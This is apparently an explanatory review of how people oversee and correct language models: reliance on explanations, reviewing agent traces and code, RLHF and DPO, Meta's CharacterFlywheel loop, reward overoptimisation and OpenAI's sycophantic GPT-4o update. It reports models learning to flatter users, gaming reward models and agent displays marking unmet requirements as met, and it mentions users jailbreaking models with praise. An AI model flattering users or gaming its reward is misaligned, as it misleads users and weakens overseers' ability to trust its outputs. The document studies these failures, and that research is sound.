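*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with commercial chatbots and presented them with a supporting explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

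| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a control should.

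The best choice depends on how often the model is right. With Theta right half the time, people made slightly more correct decisions with sources alone than with sources and explanations (52.6% against 51.5%). If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 80% of the time, people would make more correct decisions with both than with sources alone (69% against 65%), but they would still accept more of the wrong outputs.

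In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the kinds of explanation that current reasoning models offer. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. The five groups had 25 people each, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

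| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but the full reasoning did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. They also say that only showing the arguments for and against together improved both rates, but the summary also improved both, by less. These findings are all uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, which makes a seven-point difference between two groups only about one standard error.

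Choosing explanations by asking users what helps them is risky. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), but they also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, provides the most favourable evidence for explanations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But in the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

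That association is weaker evidence that explanations help people catch errors than it might appear. People can improve on their own performance just by accepting more outputs from a model that is usually right, as the loan officer did in the table above. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

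### When the explanation is easier to check than the answer

An explanation can expose an error if checking it takes less work than checking the answer from scratch. For example, someone told only that 8,051 is not a prime number would have to try many divisors to confirm it. If the explanation is that 8,051 = 83 × 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, a loan officer can check "debts are 46% of income and the limit is 40%" with a single division. If the explanation is "the applicant's overall profile suggests elevated risk", the officer has to assess the whole application again.

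Sources make checking easier only for people who open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources also spent about twice as long on a question (2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08). Because participants chose whether to click, some of the difference in accuracy may come from more careful people clicking more. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which an operator can't assume of every citation a model produces.

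Showing a fluent explanation beside the sources may undo some of the sources' benefit. Si and colleagues gave one group both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation. When the explanation was wrong, this group was right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. The groups were small (16 people each), but Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency. In their study, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers most when they appeared without an explanation.

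Visible contradictions also help people catch wrong answers. One of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' study included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. But self-contradiction was also the most common reason Si and colleagues' participants gave for rejecting a wrong explanation, at 41%.

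This cue depends on the model making a clumsy mistake. A better model will probably contradict itself less often, which would make its remaining errors harder to notice. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce people's reliance on such cues by teaching them which groups of questions a model tends to get wrong. People became better at anticipating errors, but the combined accuracy of people and model did not show the same benefit.

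### Making people think first

Some designs try to make people consider the evidence for themselves before deferring to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes these from remedies that explain the system. One such design, cognitive forcing, interrupts the quick decision to agree. For instance, a bank could require an officer to record a decision before seeing the model's advice.

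Explanations are meant to change the habits that go with over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people worked with a model whose answers contained planted errors. The least reliant participants read the task carefully, while the most reliant skipped that step and pasted whole paragraphs from the model into their work.

Si and colleagues tested a design with a similar purpose. It hid ChatGPT's verdict and showed readers an argument that the claim was true next to an argument that it was false. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right, because ChatGPT could often write a convincing case for the wrong side. At those rates, the two-sided version leads to more correct decisions only if the model is right less than 60% of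 the time. A bank might still prefer it for a more accurate model if accepting wrong outputs were expensive enough.

Other remedies have run into the same trade-off. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo, Wan and Anderson, who found that the interventions they tested reduced over-reliance on language models but did not make people better at relying on them appropriately. The loan officer, for example, could reject more advice of every kind without getting better at telling which advice is wrong.

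The main drawback is time. Reading passages took Si and colleagues' participants two and a half times as long as reading an explanation, and their accuracy was about the same. An officer who must first reach an independent decision saves little time by using the model. That may be acceptable for a few large loans, where the model serves as a second opinion, but not for a service meant to answer customers without waiting for staff.

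### Reviewing code and agents' work

A person reviewing an agent's work usually gets a trace, which logs the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) criticizes raw traces for recording what happened without organizing it around what the user asked for.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display for a web-browsing agent. It listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked them to the relevant screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four finished tasks with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

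Participants recognized wrong answers faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but their correct judgements rose only from 35 to 37 out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The study is too small for exact estimates, but a plausible cause of the higher confidence is that the display showed a green tick whenever the agent's trace listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

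People who accepted wrong answers in these studies often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sensible plan can still fail at one step, such as reading a price from the wrong page. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One participant noted that they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

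*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each used a coding agent to write six short programs. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

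Participants' confidence gave little warning of remaining defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't fix, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

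Seeing tests fail made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one whose tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, but the result fits what Dissanayake and colleagues heard in earlier interviews, where people described checking an AI system's work at first and stopping once it seemed reliable. Reviewers may therefore stop checking a deployed model that is nearly always right.

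### More outputs than anyone can read

Reviewing a million outputs a day would take about 2,100 people eight hours each if they worked at the pace of the people who read explanations in Si and colleagues' study. It would take about 5,300 people at the pace of those who read the passages. Most operators therefore have to choose which outputs people review.

The share of all errors that reviewers stop is the share they see multiplied by the fraction of those they catch. If they catch 40% of the errors they see, roughly the rate at which participants fixed the hidden defects in the coding study, reviewing a random 1% of outputs would stop only 0.4% of all errors. A monitor can increase the share they see by sending them suspicious outputs. If those outputs included 60% of the errors, the same reviewers would stop 24% of all errors. But reviewers could easily catch a smaller fraction in practice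 than in these experiments, where between a third and two-thirds of the outputs were typically wrong. Errors in a deployed system are usually much rarer, so reviewers may stop expecting them.

Reviewing a random sample is more useful for measuring a system's error rate than for stopping its errors. If reviewers find no errors in n outputs, the rule of three bounds the error rate at 3/n, but only if they would have caught every error in the sample. If they catch each error with probability c, the bound rises to about 3/(nc). With c = 40%, finding no errors in 3,000 outputs gives a bound of 0.25% instead of 0.1%. This is still a statistical guarantee, but it now also depends on an accurate value of c. A bank could estimate c by planting known errors among the outputs, if its reviewers are about as good at spotting planted errors as real ones.

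A reviewer who catches an AI agent's error may still be too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that users may get control back only after a consequential action has begun or finished. Requiring approval beforehand avoids this problem, but the agent can then work no faster than the person approving its actions. Under pressure to keep up, people may approve without looking. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they already approved commands without examining them.

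## How does human feedback change a model's behaviour?

A loan officer who catches a model's wrong answer protects one customer but does not change the model. To change it, someone has to use the officer's judgement to train it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use people's judgements to train a second model, called the reward model, to score outputs. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

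### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. Later methods build on this one.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings from about 33,000 prompts.
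3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores. No person judged the answers in this step.

Comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written answers, but they have to become numbers before they can train anything. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual mathematics. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every output has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

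P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which also turns a probe's total into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This quantity is 0.31 for a comparison where the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 where it scores 1 lower.

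Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would change nothing. A high score therefore means only that people would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, not that the answer is good. The reward model also gives each answer one score for everyone. If 73% of people choose a flattering reply over a plain one, the model learns to score the flattering reply 1 point higher, whether everyone slightly favours it or a quarter of people strongly dislike it.

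### Raising the score without drifting too far

The reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those that people compared. Developers therefore penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an output, and π_ref gives the probabilities before this training began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the outputs that the new model produces. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models diverge. The number β sets the price of diverging.

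This problem has an exact solution. At the best π, the quantity r − β ln(π/π_ref) must be the same for every output, because otherwise moving some probability from a lower one to a higher one would improve the total. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

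Suppose a model can give a customer either a flattering reply or a plain one. The flattering reply starts at 10%, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.4, so the two replies have weights of 0.74 and 0.90, and flattery rises to 0.74 / 1.64, or about 45%. Other values of β give very different results:

| β | Multiplier for the flattering reply | Its probability after training |
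|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.96% |

A lead of 1 means that 73% of people prefer flattery, yet at β = 0.2 training raises the model's rate of flattery from 10% to 94%. With a small β, RLHF can turn a moderate majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour rather than reproduce the share of people who hold that preference.

This training also cannot rule an output out, because the formula multiplies the output's original probability by an exponential, which is never zero. Suppose a dangerous reply starts at 1% and scores 2 points lower than the alternative. At β = 0.5, its probability falls to about 0.0185%, or 185 times in a million such requests. Even that figure assumes perfect training. Real training only approximates the solution, because nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible text, so RLHF makes some outputs rarer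 without guaranteeing how rare they are.

Human feedback can improve a model's behaviour substantially. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT models did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues note that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

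### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the two Z terms, because both answers have the same prompt. A developer can then adjust the language model itself until its probabilities predict which answer people preferred. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with simpler and more stable training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes both approaches as preference fine-tuning and notes that people often use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods. For someone trying to control a model, the choice of method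 matters less than the comparisons used for training, since a model trained with DPO will also learn to flatter if people prefer flattery.

### How feedback from use reaches the model

Contractors can compare a model's answers before it is deployed, and users also react to it once it is in use. User reactions arrive through several channels, with delays that vary between operators. The table gives typical delays.

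| Channel | When the operator has it | Usual path back to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating button | seconds after the answer | developers pool many ratings to train a scoring model or compare versions |
| Edited draft | when the user finishes the work | developers can pair the edited text, as preferred, with the original |
| Follow-up message | seconds to minutes | the model reads it in that conversation; developers may later extract it from the logs |
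| A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions | days or weeks | developers keep the new version or withdraw it |
| Report of a fault | hours to months | staff investigate, then change an instruction, a filter or the training data |

Pressing a rating button does not correct the model in that conversation. The click normally goes into a log and changes neither the text the model is continuing nor the model's weights. If a customer gives a thumbs-down to the bank chatbot's claim that transfers can be cancelled within 24 hours, the chatbot can repeat the claim in its next sentence. Typing "that's wrong, it's one hour" works better, but the improvement lasts only as long as the model can see the feedback, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

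Training a model on complaints in a later update changes its answers to people who never complained, because all users of a model normally share its weights. It may also change answers on subjects that nobody complained about. A customer who complained may have left before the update is released.

### A full cycle at Meta

In March 2026, researchers at Meta published an unusually detailed account of such a loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users give a character traits and instructions, then chat with it for entertainment or company. The team started from Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had released, and aimed to increase engagement, meaning how much people use the product. Each version went through the same cycle.

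1. The team deploys a version and logs its conversations. Software removes unsafe and identifying material and selects a varied sample, in which no character may account for more than 3% of the conversations.
2. Annotators compare alternative replies and choose the more engaging one. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. The team fits reward models to these choices. It also trains smaller models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes.
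4. The team generates several replies to each of many recent messages and trains the chat model on the highest-scoring ones. It then patches urgent faults with DPO and finishes with reinforcement learning.
5. After tests against benchmarks and the reward models, about 10% of users get the candidate for seven days, while another 10% keep the current version.

The last eight versions came out between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased both measures of engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the product) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all). New features account for part of the rise. In one test, letting characters generate pictures on request added 1.7% to breadth.

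The cycle also fixed specific faults. The model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the team found that its reward model was biased towards English replies. After the team collected extra comparisons and examples, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Most of that drop came before the public launch, so paid annotators contributed more to it than the public did.

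Because Meta assigned users at random, its A/B tests are good evidence that the new versions caused people to chat more over a week. They don't show that the replies were more accurate or that people benefited from chatting more. They also don't put an upper limit on the rate of rare, harmful replies, which would barely affect average use. Some abilities declined. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, while the Llama model it came from solved 68.0%.

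Feedback also went out of date quickly, so a developer can't collect human judgements once and rely on them for every later model. A reward model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in the latest batch it had learned from, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, the team trained one copy of a model on prompts from the latest version's users and another on prompts from earlier versions' users. The copy trained on recent prompts achieved 10.6% more depth.

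### Why Meta kept predicted thumbs-up out of direct training

Version 12 was the failure, with depth falling by 2.9% among real users and breadth barely changing. In the tests before release, the reward model trained on user traffic had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations had scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chat model had been overoptimised, learning to score well on one reward model without pleasing people. They now treat a large gap between the results from the two reward models as a warning and aim to keep the win rate near 60%, with 65% as the limit.

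A prediction of real users' thumbs-up might seem a better target than annotators' opinions, since it comes from the people the product serves. In a small study, the predictions did agree closely with the main reward model. But Nie and colleagues found several biases that a model could exploit if reinforcement learning rewarded it for a predicted thumbs-up:

- Users rarely reward a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
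- Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The predictor therefore learns to favour flattery, and the researchers compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and picture requests. The predictor can score well by recognizing the type of chat and ignoring the quality of the reply.
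- A user who is already happy may approve of a mediocre reply, so the predictor gives too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

The team therefore used its predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help rank candidate replies in step 4. Ranking puts less pressure on the model than direct training does. Suppose again that flattery has a 10% chance in each draw and that the predictor always ranks it first. Picking the best of four draws would select flattery 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), while direct training at β = 0.2 could raise its share to 94% if it scored 1 point higher than other replies. Picking from four draws cannot make a reply more than four times as likely, but the effect could still build up if the developer repeated the selection in every cycle.

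An unwanted habit can grow during training even when the reward model cannot reward it. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model imitating and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations.

### What users' feedback contains

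Meta could collect millions of reactions, but most studies have to rely on public logs. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who received free access in return for sharing them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort WildChat's user messages. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 27% tried an earlier request again with feedback, such as a clarification or complaint. 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

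Feedback looks even more common in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), whose team read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. The sample is small, and the two teams define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a substantially reworded request as feedback, while Jin and colleagues count it as a new request. Feedback is also hard to detect with software. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

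Even correctly identified praise can be a poor guide for training. In both WildChat and a second set of logs called LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. Some users also used praise to encourage the model while jailbreaking it, which means coaxing it past its safety training. A developer who trained on all praise without distinguishing these cases would teach the model to give in to such users.

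Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on human feedback. The simplest method makes replies that earned praise more likely and replies that drew complaints less likely. When they applied it to a small open model, Vicuna-7B, using LMSYS, the model's score on a benchmark of difficult user requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They also trained Vicuna on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of the replies that had drawn complaints. Vicuna did better on short questions when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaint than when it had answered afresh (6.68 out of 10, compared with 6.53), but worse on the difficult requests (24.5, compared with 28.7). They suggest that the difficult requests were already clear, and that learning to guess at unstated wishes made the model follow clear instructions less closely.

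Jin and colleagues had more success with reasoning problems. After they trained a small Llama model on answers revised in response to feedback, its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the feedback came from simulated users, who always pointed to a real mistake. Real users can be wrong, change their minds or want something unusual. Meta had the same problem with trained annotators. Training raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting one annotator's choice from 59% to 60% at best, but raised it from 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

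### What users notice and models miss

Noisy feedback can still contain information that the developer has no other way to get. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting errors in good answers. One error changed a database command so that it deleted all users instead of only inactive ones. They then asked a model to improve the answer, with or without a message explaining how to fix the error. They repeated the test with complaints from real conversations. A stronger model judged whether each new answer had resolved the issue.

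| Model and source of the issues | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Gemini could fix most planted errors without feedback, so the feedback mattered for the rest. Vaguer feedback helped less. Gemini resolved 92.8% when told what the problem was but not how to fix it, and 89.7% when told only that something was wrong.

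For the planted errors that Gemini had fixed only when given feedback, the researchers then asked the stronger model which of the two answers was better, without showing it the feedback. It chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases. On the real conversations, it chose the answer that resolved the complaint in 34% of cases, and otherwise declared a tie or chose the other answer. The stronger model tended to miss the same errors as the first model and to favour changes of style.

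The planted errors provide stronger evidence than the real conversations, because a person checking the automatic verdicts on whether an issue had been resolved agreed with them well on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly on the real conversations (0.24). The models revised their answers on the spot, without any training, so the benefit for a trained model is expected but not shown.

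If it holds, Liu and colleagues may have underestimated the value of feedback, because they measured it with automatic judges. Developers would also face a difficult choice when they filter feedback. Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that their reward model scored below the original answer. Such a filter removes bad advice, but it may also remove corrections that only a user could have supplied. A bank could avoid this by having staff check a sample of complaints against its policies.

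### Which feedback should change the default?

A correct complaint may still be a poor reason to change the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction helps with this user's request, but other people who ask for pasta may want cheese. The researchers used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to every future user with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications checked.

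Li and colleagues build this distinction into training. Their system splits each message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. The system uses points that every valid answer must satisfy, such as factual corrections, to train the model's default behaviour. It uses points that pick out one kind of valid answer, such as an explanation with a kitchen analogy, to train a second component that decides case by case whether a refinement is needed. It trains neither on unclear or unrelated points. A language model sorts the points, and if it makes a mistake, one person's taste can still become everyone's default.

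### Learning with fixed weights

An operator can also give the model a memory instead of changing its weights. After each conversation, the system writes a short lesson into a searchable store, which the model can consult in later conversations. A bank's store might contain the rule "when a customer asks to cancel a transfer, check that less than an hour has passed". The lesson takes effect as soon as the next conversation, without retraining. Staff can also read the rule and delete it, which they can't do with a change spread across billions of weights.

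*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested such a memory on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents, then make the right changes to a database. It attempted every task four times. One version of the agent had no memory. Another was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and a third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

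| Agent | No memory | Success or failure only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

The percentages are average success rates over the four attempts. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 successes in the first round of tasks to 23 in the last, and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. The lessons also carried over between models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, so an operator could replace a model without losing everything the old one had learned.

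However, memory depends on the agent looking up the right rule and following it. After Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The lessons also seem to have been narrow. When the agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet its success rate on first attempts was no better than without memory. The experiment therefore suggests that the agent can learn to handle a recurring situation, but not that it gets better at the job in general.

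Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version only once. Their feedback was always correct because software compared the final database with the right answer. A real bank would get some of its feedback from customers, who may be mistaken or dishonest. Several agents can share one memory store, so a false lesson from one conversation could reach all of them by the next conversation.

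## What goes wrong when a model is trained on approval?

Suppose a bank retrains its chatbot on customers' ratings and the share of thumbs-up clicks rises. The answers may have improved, or the chatbot may have become better at pleasing people. Training on approval rewards both, so the bank can't tell from the clicks alone which happened. If developers push this training too far, they cause overoptimisation, in which a measure of quality keeps rising while real quality falls. When the measure is approval, a common result is sycophancy, where the model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

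### True quality rises, then falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation to study what happens to real quality as optimisation drives up a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller models. They then tracked how the smaller models and the original reward model scored the results.

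They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and software keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With either method, true quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept going up. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and quality is zero at the start, best-of-n sampling followed

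R(d) = d(α − βd)

and reinforcement learning followed R(d) = d(α − β ln d). A larger α means that quality improves faster at first, and a larger β means that it turns down sooner. (This β has nothing to do with the price of divergence in RLHF.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would see steady progress the whole way.

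Random errors in the reward model explain only part of this curve. Suppose its score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same spread. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects those with favorable errors as well as good ones, so quality still rises, but only half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern. For instance, the reward model might badly overrate a certain kind of unusual answer.

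In these experiments, penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point only stopped it earlier along the same curve, without raising the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Training the reward models on more comparisons did help. With fewer than about 2,000, they predicted preferences little better than chance.

Later work found the same problem in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used to measure quality. Models can exploit a preference for long answers, but correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

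Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the data cannot support any further divergence, and the developer risks optimising for the reward model's mistakes. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises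 the limit by only 37%.

The proof assumes that the true quality of each answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution, so for a real model the formula is a guide rather than a guarantee. The formula also gives only an upper limit on improvement, and a model within that limit may not have improved at all. In experiments where a reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for people, the predicted dependence on M fitted the peak quality well. R², the share of variation that the formula accounts for, was 0.97 to 0.99 with error-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise had changed a third of the labels.

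Developers can also score each answer with several reward models, so that a poor answer has to get a high score from all of them to succeed. Research that Aouad and colleagues cite found that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Reward models trained on similar judgements may make the same mistakes.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

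OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

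Changing the weights on training signals can make training favor flattery. This can happen even when nobody intends it and both signals are useful for most answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the main signal and 2 points higher on thumbs-up. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on thumbs-up, the flattering reply scores 0.7 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher.

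Before release, the update passed OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated tests and A/B results ahead of the testers' judgment (Willison, 2025, commentary on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published under the same title).

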